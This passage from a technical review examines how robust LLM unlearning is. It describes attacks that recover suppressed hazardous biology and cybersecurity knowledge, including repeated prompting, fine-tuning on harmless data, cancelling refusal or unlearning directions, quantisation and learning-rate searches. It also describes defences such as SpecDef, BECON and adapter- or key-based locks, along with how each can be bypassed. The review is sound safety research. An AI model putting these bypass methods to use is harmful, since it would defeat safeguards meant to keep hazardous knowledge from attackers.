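Ordinary conversation can also bring answers back. In the simplest test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026), the user asks a model to reconsider its answer without saying whether it was right. This raised the WMDP biology accuracy of Llama-3-8B, unlearned using NPO with retain-set training, from 25.4% to 52.8%. The model changed 32.6% of its answers and gained 27.4 percentage points, so at least 84% of the changes must have ended on the right option, whereas switching to another option at random would succeed at most a third of the time. The user supplied no information, so this is some of the clearest evidence that NPO leaves knowledge in the weights.

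In Pan and Wang's other form of self-correction, the user tells the model when it is wrong and asks again. The results look more striking but are weaker evidence of recovery, because the feedback rules out one option. A model that knew nothing would score 25% on the first try and 50% after the second. Most of the gradient ascent and NPO models reach around 70%, which is still well above that baseline. However, only someone who already knows the answer can give this feedback reliably.

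A third test put a conversation about other questions before the final question. This raised many of the gradient ascent and NPO models from about 25% to between 30% and 35%. For one version of NPO on Llama, a conversation about sociology worked as well as one about hazardous biology (33.4% and 33.0%), so the gain did not come from learning biology in the conversation. With the same method on Zephyr, the biology conversation led to a much higher score than the sociology one (35.0% and 26.1%). The biology conversation also raised the original Zephyr by almost four points, so part of the gain may come from new information.

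### Which methods resisted best

RMU has the best record of resisting prompts on hazardous biology, and it resisted them in all three of these WMDP studies. When Pan and Wang asked the models to reconsider, the RMU versions of Llama and Zephyr scored 26.8% and 29.2%, slightly lower than before. When they told the RMU models that their first choice was wrong and removed that option, the models chose correctly from the remaining three only 35% to 37% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. NPO models chose correctly about 60% of the time.

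RMU's results are less favourable on the invented authors. It leaked more than the other three methods in Gupta and colleagues' study, although it was second best in Rybak and colleagues' prompt search. Weak tuning could explain the leakage, since RMU also had the lowest forget quality of the four. *ST²U* (2026) reports that RMU was more vulnerable when a harmless conversation came before the request or when the attacker sampled 32 replies per prompt.

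Some of this resistance comes from damage to the model. The GradDiff model had the lowest leak rate in the TOFU prompt search, but it answered one plain question with a long string of quotation marks. Llama with RMU also broke down after a conversation containing WMDP biology questions, and its MMLU score fell from 55.2% to 23.0%. Pan and Wang call this kind of resistance behavioural rigidity, and found that stronger gradient ascent and NPO training also made models stop revising their answers.

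A score of exactly 24.67% on WMDP biology, or 314 of 1,273 questions, appears repeatedly in the results of Diamant and colleagues and in those of Pan and Wang, across different methods and prompts. A model that always chose the same letter would produce this repetition. A prompt attack cannot raise the accuracy of a model stuck on one letter, even if its weights still hold the answers.

Jang and colleagues looked for knowledge hidden by the answer format and found little. The RMU model gave a valid letter for only 40% of questions, but the probabilities of the four letters did not reveal much more than its replies. They conclude that formatting problems explain many earlier reports of recovered knowledge. However, their check still depended on the model linking its answer to a letter.

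Anthropic tested 23 unlearned models on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions without answer letters, comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts instead, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report from November. Fourteen of the models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In models trained with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, the answer seemed to form partway through the layers before later ones suppressed it. The methods that looked best on the lettered test appeared to rely on cybersecurity text disrupting the model's internal computation, which is also how RMU is meant to work.

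A user who sees only text cannot compare probabilities this way, so these 14 models might still withhold the answers in a chat. The WMDP studies don't test this because they all score multiple-choice answers. Someone seeking hazardous knowledge would have no options to give the model and would need it to write the answer out.

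## Can retraining or altering the model recover the restricted knowledge?

An attacker who can fine-tune an unlearned model can make it answer again without a clever prompt, but it is hard to tell whether the training recovers old knowledge or teaches it again. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned their RMU model on the forget set, its cybersecurity score came back. The forget set covers the same material as the test, so the model may have relearned that material from the fine-tuning data.

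### The held-out recovery test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test whether retraining recovers a model's old knowledge or teaches it again. They make a model unlearn a list of independent facts and split the list in two. The attacker retrains the model on the first part, and the researchers test it on the second. Learning when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain, for example, does not help anyone guess when Pac-Man came out. If a model retrained on the first date can then give the second, the second date must still have been in its weights, as with vitamin K in the warfarin example.

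Their definition of removal is strict. For a fact that nobody could guess, let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U(\theta)$ the weights afterwards. The fact is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The weights would then give no hint whether Pac-Man came out in 1980 or 1981. Retraining can prove that a fact is still there, but it can't prove that one is gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some of them might not expose the rest.

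The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and 785 WMDP questions chosen to overlap as little as possible. Each run retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, each tuned so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by at most 5%. Deeb and Roger then calculated

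$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

The rate was at least 88% for all three methods on all three sets. This slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, a rate of 88% would mean the retrained model scored 57%, which is about 80% of the way from guessing to the original score. Deeb and Roger also strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained knowledge had dropped to 25%, and retraining still recovered the dates.

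The results differed for facts that the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned it on randomly generated names and birth years, then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for gradient difference and wrong-answer training. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything. The result might be fragile, since retraining did recover the facts in an earlier version of the dataset that accidentally gave some people two birth years. If it holds more widely, it confirms the suspicion that TOFU makes unlearning look better than it is.

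Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can detect knowledge that is certainly still in the model. They trained birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

### Retraining on harmless material

An attacker may not need any restricted facts at all. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacked three restricted versions of Zephyr-7B, using RMU, NPO with a retain loss, and DPO with refusals as the chosen responses. These are their scores on WMDP biology in per cent, where the original model scored 64.4%:

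| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Cancelling one direction per layer in the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Deleting 0.9% to 2.4% of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Adding a prefix optimised with access to the weights | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

Ten harmless examples could not have taught the models expert virology, and a thousand restored all the lost accuracy in all three. RMU, which resisted prompts best, was the easiest to undo here, probably because it leaves most of the weights unchanged and pushes the activations in one fixed direction, which a little training can cancel. The DPO model resisted every attack in the table better than RMU did, so Łucki and colleagues question whether unlearning has any advantage over ordinary refusal training.

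Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, likewise found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance after RMU and another method, LLMU. A 2026 experiment fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school maths problems, which are even further from biology. The RMU version's score on WMDP biology rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%. The NPO version's score rose from 26.8% to 49.3%, while a version trained to say "I don't know" gained only five points. The GradDiff version gained 28 points, but its MMLU score rose from chance level by even more, so the maths training had repaired a generally broken model whose weights had evidently kept much of the biology.

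This is a problem for companies that sell fine-tuning. They can screen a customer's training data for hazardous biology, but that screening would not catch a set of maths problems.

### Changing activations without training

Łucki and colleagues recovered all of the RMU model's accuracy without changing its weights. While the model ran, they cancelled the average difference between its activations and the original model's at each layer. This difference is a single direction per layer, which is far too little to store the answers to 1,273 questions, so the answers must have come from the unlearned model's own weights. The method is more useful as a diagnosis than as an attack because anyone who has the original model has no reason to attack the unlearned one. However, they also developed a version that does not need the original.

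The 2026 experiment with the maths problems tested the more specific idea that unlearned models retain their knowledge but withhold it through ordinary refusal. In many chat models, a single direction in the activations controls refusal, and cancelling it makes the model comply. Only one of the six models, a variant of RMU, had such a clean direction. Cancelling it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but the biology score did not rise, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points.

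Refusal and unlearning therefore seem to be separate mechanisms in that model. Cancelling a different direction, based on how unlearning had changed the model's activations on biology text, raised its score from 34.3% to 57.9%, so the null result does not mean that the knowledge was gone. Cancelling random directions had no such effect. The other five models did not allow a clean test of the refusal idea, in some cases because they had stopped refusing or wrote incoherent text.

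Cancelling the biology direction also raised RMU's score from 28.0% to 53.9% and NPO's from 26.6% to 56.4%. The "I don't know" model's score rose only from 34.9% to 42.1%, and GradDiff and a variant of NPO showed no confirmed recovery. However, when the two RMU models explained their newly correct choices, only 40% to 47% of the explanations supported the answer. The figure was only about 60% for questions they had answered correctly throughout, so much of the confusion came from the unlearning itself. NPO's text was incoherent, so its higher score may be of little use to an attacker.

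### Storing the weights at lower precision

Sometimes nobody even has to attack the model. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. A simple version rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits and the maximum is over a group of weights. In an invented group whose largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1 with four bits and 0.00625 with eight. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.51, four-bit rounding turns both values into 0.5 and the change disappears. Eight-bit rounding keeps them apart.

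Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested gradient ascent and NPO on the news articles and books in MUSE. Models unlearned with the versions that also protected other knowledge kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after four-bit quantisation. Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to the small learning rates and retain losses that developers use to avoid damaging the model, which leave the unlearned weights very close to the originals. Larger learning rates on selected parts of the model helped, but made the outcome depend heavily on the settings.

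This explanation is incomplete, because it implies that four-bit rounding should also erase most light fine-tuning, which it normally doesn't. Yuan and Yuan (2026) explain why in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*. In the invented group, a weight that moves from 0.551 to 0.541 crosses a rounding boundary, so its four-bit value drops from 0.6 to 0.5, ten times the real change. Only about one weight in ten crosses a boundary, so the average change survives.

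Yuan and Yuan trace much of the failure to the software that does the unlearning. Many programs keep the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which larger numbers have wider gaps between them. Near 0.05, neighbouring values are about 0.00024 apart, so a training step of 0.00001 always rounds back to the starting value. Only weights close to zero can change, and several four-bit formats then round those small changes away. The standard MUSE software left 83% of the weights unchanged. OpenUnlearning, the framework Dorna and colleagues used for their comparison, left 88% to 95% unchanged on a single graphics processor. On several processors it switches to more precise copies of the weights, so the same method could pass a quantisation test on one machine and fail on another.

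The remedy is to round each step up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve the average. On MUSE news, random rounding cut the four-bit models' score for reproducing articles word for word from 30.2 to 0.09. These models had forgotten too much, so Yuan and Yuan also compared checkpoints from earlier in training, where quantisation raised the score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and by 2.1 with random rounding.

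In this experiment, quantisation recovered wording rather than knowledge. The score on questions about the articles fell from 49.4 to 48.4 after quantisation with ordinary rounding. NPO had left much of the content accessible even before quantisation, as in Fan and colleagues' test on MUSE news.

Other approaches also seem to cope with compression. *KUDA* (2026), which changes internal representations, reports no consistent recovery on MUSE or WMDP after four-bit or eight-bit quantisation, and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) makes the change through adapters instead. A developer can also test the compressed model before releasing it. Retraining is harder to defend against because the developer doesn't know what training the attacker will use.

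### Searching over learning rates

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, turned out to matter a great deal. In February 2026, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, ran relearning attacks on ten earlier defences at up to five learning rates. They counted the training steps until a model passed 60% on WMDP biology. Here are five of the ten, with an undefended model for comparison:

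| Model | Accuracy before attack | Steps at rate $10^{-6}$ | Steps at rate $10^{-5}$ | Steps at rate $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | over 510 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | over 510 | 40 | 46 |
| TAR | 29.0% | over 510 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 40.8% | – | over 510 | 126 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |

All ten defences failed at some learning rate. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, was still at 30.7% after 510 steps at the lowest rate, and a researcher who stopped there would have called it a success. At ten times that rate, it lasted 66 steps. Similarly, Deeb and Roger found in 2024 that RepNoise, also designed to resist tampering, failed once they tried enough settings.

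This test differs from the held-out one. Even the undefended Llama needed training to get from 48.2% to 60%, so the attack taught the models something as well as unlocking what they knew. The model with filtered pretraining data also eventually passed 60%, although its developers had tried to keep hazardous biology out of it. The results show that relearning takes little training, but not how much of the knowledge was still in the weights. For an attacker who has suitable training texts, the amount of training needed matters more than how much knowledge remained.

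Rosati and colleagues also built their own defence, SpecDef, which tries to make all fine-tuning fail. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate is above $2/\sigma_{\max}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the loss. SpecDef increases the curvature by multiplying the largest singular values of some weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input. If a matrix is $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, SpecDef replaces $\Sigma$ with an inflated $\tilde\Sigma$ and inserts an extra layer $C$ that cancels the change:

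$$W' = U\tilde\Sigma V^\top, \qquad C = U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top, \qquad CW' = W$$

The model gives the same answers as before, but ordinary training steps are now far too large. With a multiplier of 10,000, fine-tuning wrecked the model at all five learning rates. Lowering the rate further does not help the attacker, because the steps eventually become too small to have any effect.

They then broke SpecDef with an attack that assumes knowledge of how it works. The attacker can restructure the model so that normal training works again, but this makes the model larger. For a small model with every layer protected, the attack required four to ten times as many parameters, depending on the multiplier. Rosati and colleagues proved that a similar attack works against any defence that relies only on slowing training down in this way. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is one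 of the main reasons people download open-weight models.

### Sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware training tries to make the forgetting survive small changes to the weights. In place of the ordinary forget loss, it minimises the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta)$$

This favours flat regions, where the loss stays low whichever way the weights move. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so an attacker should have to move them further to recover the knowledge.

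The gain in Rosati and colleagues' test was small. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, NPO with sharpness-aware training lasted 43 steps and plain NPO lasted 40. At $3 \times 10^{-5}$ the figures were 63 and 46, but they varied a lot between runs. Both versions stayed below 60% only at the lowest rate, where they finished at 45.6% and 50.6%. Trying several learning rates, which is about the simplest way an attacker can adapt, was enough to overcome both versions.

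### Unlearning through minor components

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (May 2026) offered an explanation for why relearning is so easy. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to a model's activations on forget-set text. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Unlearning changed the activations less along the many minor components, and relearning reversed less of that change.

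A simplified model of training gives an approximate formula for the share of the change that an attack reverses along component $k$:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. To take invented values, if $c\sigma_k^2$ is 0.5 for a dominant component and 0.005 for a minor one, ten steps reverse 99% of the change along the first and 5% along the second. After 1,000 steps the formula gives 99% for the minor component too, so on its own it predicts delay rather than protection. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the attacker's training signal along minor components averages out over many examples and never recovers them reliably.

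Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average direction and the dominant components from the activations before calculating the forget loss:

$$P_\perp(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k \rangle\, v_k$$

Here $h$ is an activation vector, $v_0$ is the average direction and the other $v_k$ are the dominant components. The forget loss then acts mainly on what remains. Xiao and colleagues combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of MLP blocks away from their original directions. They also tested an older technique called CIR, which removes dominant components from the training gradient. These are accuracies in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP cybersecurity, using Deeb and Roger's held-out test:

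| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU with MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

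With the best combination, retraining recovered only about 20% of the original knowledge after correcting for guessing, compared with about 94% for MLP Breaking alone, and MMLU barely changed. CIR accounts for most of the improvement. MCU on its own lowered the score after retraining by only one to four points, though it helped more when added to CIR. The held-out set has fewer than 157 questions, so the standard error of a single score is about four points, and the 5.6-point gap between the last two rows could be partly due to chance.

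The attacker in this comparison uses standard fine-tuning. An attacker who knew about MCU might train for longer or try to amplify the training signal along the minor components, and these scores do not show whether the protection would withstand either approach.

### Immunisation by plateau regions

The newest of these defences, BECON, makes the first steps of relearning unproductive. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) published it in November in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. Immunisation is training that makes a model harder to fine-tune for a chosen purpose. Earlier work on it concentrated on the condition number, the ratio of the loss's sharpest curvature to its gentlest. A high ratio tends to slow gradient descent, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that training can still progress quickly if the slope at the starting point is steep, so they also flatten the slope.

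Let $\mathcal{L}_H$ be the loss that an attacker would try to lower. BECON simulates one attack step of length $\rho$ and penalises the improvement it brings:

$$\mathcal{L}_H(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_H\left(\theta - \rho\,\frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_H}{\lVert\nabla \mathcal{L}_H\rVert}\right) \approx \rho\,\lVert\nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\rVert$$

Minimising this puts the model on a plateau where the attacker's gradient is small. A second penalty raises the condition number. In a test where 20% of a customer's fine-tuning data was harmful, 23.9% of replies were harmful with ordinary safety training. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%.

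For unlearning, Nguyen and colleagues added BECON to NPO on Zephyr-7B and then fine-tuned the model on forget-set examples. They measured effectiveness as one minus accuracy on WMDP biology, so guessing scores 0.75. After three epochs, or passes through the relearning data, plain NPO fell from 0.74 to 0.49, while NPO with BECON stayed at 0.74. With 60 relearning examples, plain NPO scored 0.37 (63% accuracy) and NPO with BECON scored 0.64 (36% accuracy).

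All of these relearning attacks used a single learning rate, $10^{-5}$. This is a serious gap given Rosati and colleagues' results, and Nguyen and colleagues' tests of BECON on harmful requests suggest that a search over attack settings would find stronger attacks. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, 1.0% of replies were harmful at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, compared with 34.3% at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The share also rose from 1.0% after five epochs to 50.2% after fifty. Nguyen and colleagues accept that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

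These tests varied the strength of the attack but did not include an attack designed to escape the plateau. An obvious candidate is an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the curvature of the loss, since such optimisers are designed to handle high condition numbers. Rosati and colleagues found that these optimisers easily undid earlier defences of this type.

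## Locks placed in adapters or in the arrangement of the weights

Unlearning tries to suppress knowledge in weights that every user runs. SudoLM's secret key has the same weakness, because one set of weights produces both the answer and the refusal. A developer can instead use the key, or the user's login, to change which computation runs. An unauthorised user then gets a different model, ideally one that does not use the restricted knowledge.

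### One adapter for each domain

The simplest way to do this is with adapters, which are small sets of added weights. The common LoRA type leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter in which $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows adds about 66,000 more. Switching the adapter off restores $W_0$ exactly.

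In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) use adapters to apply an organisation's access rules to a model fine-tuned on its documents. They define a security domain as a set of records that require the same credentials, such as the files that only a clinic's doctors may open. The developer trains adapters on these domains. When a user sends a question, the server looks up which domains that user may see and runs the model with the matching adapters. The list of permitted domains stays on the server, so the user can't change it.

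The paper offers three designs for users with access to several domains. Activate switches on the adapter for each relevant domain, Merge combines the adapters into one, and Union trains a separate adapter on each combination of domains. Union could require training many adapters, since ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations.

To audit such a system, Jayaraman and colleagues propose a measure called access advantage. Let $\text{rel}(q, S)$ be a score from 0 to 1 for how well the model answers question $q$ when it runs with the adapters for a set of domains $S$. If $S_u$ is the set that a user may see, and $S_v$ is any set that does not overlap with it, the system has an access advantage of $\alpha$ when

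$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim S_u}\big[\text{rel}(q, S_u) - \text{rel}(q, S_v)\big] \geq \alpha$$

The questions all come from the user's own domains, so the measure shows how much worse the answers become with the wrong adapters. One version, the Domain Distinguishability Index, uses scores from membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a text was in the training data. The other, the Utility Gap Index, uses scores from ordinary tests of usefulness.

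Access advantage is the difference between accuracy with the right adapter and accuracy with the wrong one, so it can look good while an unauthorised user still gets most of the answers. It is 0.2 for accuracies of 80% and 60%, and also for 45% and 25%. This matters for WMDP, one of the four datasets in the paper's experiments, because Llama-3-8B already answers about 70% of its biology questions correctly without any adapter. An adapter can restrict only what the developer teaches through it, so this approach suits a company's private records much better than virology.

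### A key that selects an adapter

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) applies the same idea to personal data. Its method, LOCKET, is unrelated to He and colleagues' earlier Locket. The developer fine-tunes a revealing adapter on the original documents and a defended adapter on a version in which software has masked names and other personal details. The developer can also train the defended adapter with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single record.

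The key is a string of 20 letters and digits at the start of the prompt. A private copy of the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, treats the whole string as one token. LOCKET then runs the model twice. In the first pass, a small network called a router uses the hidden state at the key's position to select an adapter. LOCKET then deletes the key and generates the reply in the second pass with the selected adapter.

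Text after the key, including a jailbreak, cannot affect the router's choice of adapter. In this kind of language model, the hidden state at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, and only a fixed start marker comes before the key. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested this with 3,922 prompts, including altered keys, instructions to ignore the key and real keys in the wrong place, and the router chose the intended adapter every time. When they tried each of the 128,259 vocabulary tokens in the key's position, only the key selected the revealing adapter.

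The vocabulary test is easier to pass than it looks, because the router was trained partly on tokens that had nearly opened the lock in earlier sweeps. The result is still convincing for this router, because an attacker can only choose tokens from that vocabulary. It also suggests that the router is unnecessary. If exactly one token should open the lock, ordinary software could compare the key with a stored value and select the adapter.

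The protection depends on what the defended adapter has learned. In one test, an attacker picks the name missing from a document out of 50 candidates, so random guessing succeeds 2% of the time. On court cases, the attack on Qwen3-8B succeeded 52.6% of the time with the key and 7.5% without it. In another test, 15,000 texts generated by a one-billion-parameter Llama model contained 46 real personal details with the key and three without it.

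Shaaban and Elmahallawy also trained three revealing adapters on different datasets, each with its own key. The table shows how often the name-guessing attack succeeded, in per cent:

| Key supplied | Court cases | Business reviews | Company emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key for that dataset | 29.4 | 28.9 | 40.6 |
| A key for another dataset (average of two) | 9.1 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Wrong key or none | 11.7 | 5.1 | 6.1 |

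Measured by attack success, the access advantage is about 0.20 for the court cases, 0.22 for the reviews and 0.35 for the emails. An attacker with a valid key for one dataset did about as well on the other two as an attacker with no key.

Even with masking, an attacker could still tell better than chance whether a document was in the training data, scoring 0.63 where chance is 0.5. The defended adapter trained with differential privacy reduced the score to 0.50. A stolen key works until the organisation replaces it, which requires only a new key and a short retraining of the router. Shaaban and Elmahallawy did not test attackers who search adaptively for inputs that fool the router or who try to recover the key from the model's behaviour.

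### Adapters that make the model refuse

Locket, by contrast, starts with a base model that has every feature and uses adapters to block some of them. He et al. designed it for companies that want to sell features such as maths or coding separately. Users need no password beyond their normal login. The service checks what each user has paid for and attaches a refusal adapter for every other feature.

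Each adapter trains on refusal pairs like those for DPO, but He and colleagues add latent adversarial training. For each prompt $x$, they first search for a small change $\delta$ to the model's activations that makes it answer anyway. They then train the adapter to refuse despite that change, by minimising

$$-\log \pi_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(\text{answer} \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

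A KL penalty on general conversation protects other abilities.

Adding several refusal adapters together causes a problem, because they all push the model towards refusing. The combined model answered every prompt with "Sorry, sorry". He and colleagues therefore limit the strength of the sum in each layer. If $\Delta W_i$ is the change from adapter $i$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch its input, they shrink the sum whenever

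$$\Big\lVert \sum_i \Delta W_i \Big\rVert > \tau \max_i \lVert \Delta W_i \rVert$$

until the two sides are equal. Suppose two adapters each have strength 1 and push in the same direction. Their sum has strength 2, and with $\tau = 0.8$ the method scales it down to 0.8. Of eight standard ways of merging adapters, seven made a DeepSeek maths model refuse nearly everything, and the eighth failed to lock the features.

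With up to four features, Locket reduced every locked feature's score to zero, and no unlocked feature lost more than seven points. The strongest automated prompt search, which usually got past the password-locked baseline, succeeded against Locket at most 5% of the time. Adversarial training may explain much of this difference, because the baseline did not have it, so the comparison doesn't show that adapters are inherently safer than passwords.

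Locket worked less well when it locked more features. When He and colleagues locked seven, the model still scored 6% to 11% on four of them, and its score on philosophy, the only feature left unlocked, fell from 49% to 34%. They also tuned $\tau$ separately for each combination of features, so although Locket trains only one adapter per feature, the number of combinations to tune grows quickly.

Locket is also less safe than the clinic's adapters if the server fails to load one. Without a refusal adapter, Locket gives the user the unrestricted model, whereas a user missing one of the clinic's adapters gets a model that was never trained on the clinic's records.

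### Limiting the computation for each request

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, apply the principle of least privilege to the model's internal computation. They replace selected weight matrices with products $BA$, as in LoRA, but here the product stands in for the whole matrix. For each request, the service sets a limit $g$ and uses only the first $g$ columns of $B$ and the first $g$ rows of $A$:

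$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} B_{:,i}\, A_{i,:}$$

The output of $W(g)$ can vary in at most $g$ directions, so lowering $g$ reduces the range of computations the model can perform. Raising $g$ only adds directions, so the restriction is fully reversible. Each training step optimises the model at the maximum $g$ and at one random lower value to keep it usable at every setting.

A deployed system needs a monitor to collect information about the request, an allocator to choose $g$, and an enforcer to apply it. In tests on Pythia-1B, lowering the limit hurt accuracy more on hard versions of a bracket-matching task than on easy ones. A policy that started with a low limit and raised it when the model seemed uncertain reached its accuracy targets with a lower average limit than a fixed setting did.

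A single limit for the whole model restricts subjects by difficulty rather than danger, so it can't restrict virology without also restricting other hard subjects. Rauba and colleagues therefore also lowered the limit in selected blocks of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Some combinations reduced the model's scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, with little effect on other subjects. The model is very small, and they measured test scores rather than resistance to an attacker.

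The paper overstates its case when it argues that repeated or cleverly worded questions cannot recover a suppressed ability unless the service raises the limit. The limit rules out some computations, but nobody has shown that the rest can't produce the restricted answer. Rauba and colleagues themselves warn elsewhere that adaptive prompts or fine-tuning may recover suppressed abilities. In their experiments, the allocator bases its choice on the prompt alone, which a user can write to look harmless or difficult. An allocator that used the account's verified permissions would be harder to manipulate.

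### What happens if the weights get out

All four designs rely on a server that chooses the computation. Someone with every file can make that choice themselves:

| Design | How someone with all the weights gets past it | What must stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Permissioned LLMs | Switch on any domain's adapter | The domain adapters and users' login details |
| LOCKET | Switch on the revealing adapter, with no need for the key | The revealing adapters, the keys and the private tokenizer |
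| Locket | Leave the refusal adapters off | The base model |
| Least-privilege models | Set the limit to its maximum | The full set of weights |

None of these locks works after a full release, but two of the methods allow a partial one. Permissioned LLMs and Locket both leave the base model unchanged. With Permissioned LLMs, a developer could publish the base model and withhold the private adapters, but with Locket the base model has to stay hidden. A developer could also publish a least-privilege model with the higher-numbered columns and rows deleted, but the remaining ones might still hold some of the restricted knowledge.

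### A key that rearranges the weights

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, aim to publish everything except a short key. Each of their Tiered Language Models has one set of weights that works in two arrangements. Anyone who downloads the model gets the public arrangement. The key is a list of swaps that moves about 5% of the weights to other places in the network, and the rearranged model has extra knowledge or abilities.

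Each swap exchanges two matching parts from different layers, either single MLP neurons, with their incoming and outgoing weights, or attention heads. For example, a neuron from the third layer might trade places with one from the ninth. The weights keep their values, but each neuron now receives different input and sends its output to a different place.

Locking a model by rearranging its weights doesn't work if the model is already trained. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, its MMLU accuracy fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The model has to learn both arrangements from the beginning, so the researchers trained their own models, with 180 million and 650 million parameters, on English web text.

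**Joint pretraining.** Let $S$ be the weights that the key moves and $R$ the rest. Each training step runs the same text through both arrangements, giving a loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pub}}$ for the public one and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{key}}$ for the keyed one. The two groups of weights then receive different gradients:

$$g_S = \nabla_S \mathcal{L}_{\text{key}}, \qquad g_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_R \mathcal{L}_{\text{pub}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_R \mathcal{L}_{\text{key}}$$

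The public arrangement still contains the weights in $S$, but training never adjusts them to suit that arrangement. Training can improve it only by changing $R$, so it comes to depend less on $S$. This prepares the model for the next stage, which changes $S$ substantially.

**Private fine-tuning.** The developer now freezes $R$ and trains $S$ on the private data, using the keyed arrangement. Changing $S$ could still disturb the public model, so the loss includes a KL penalty:

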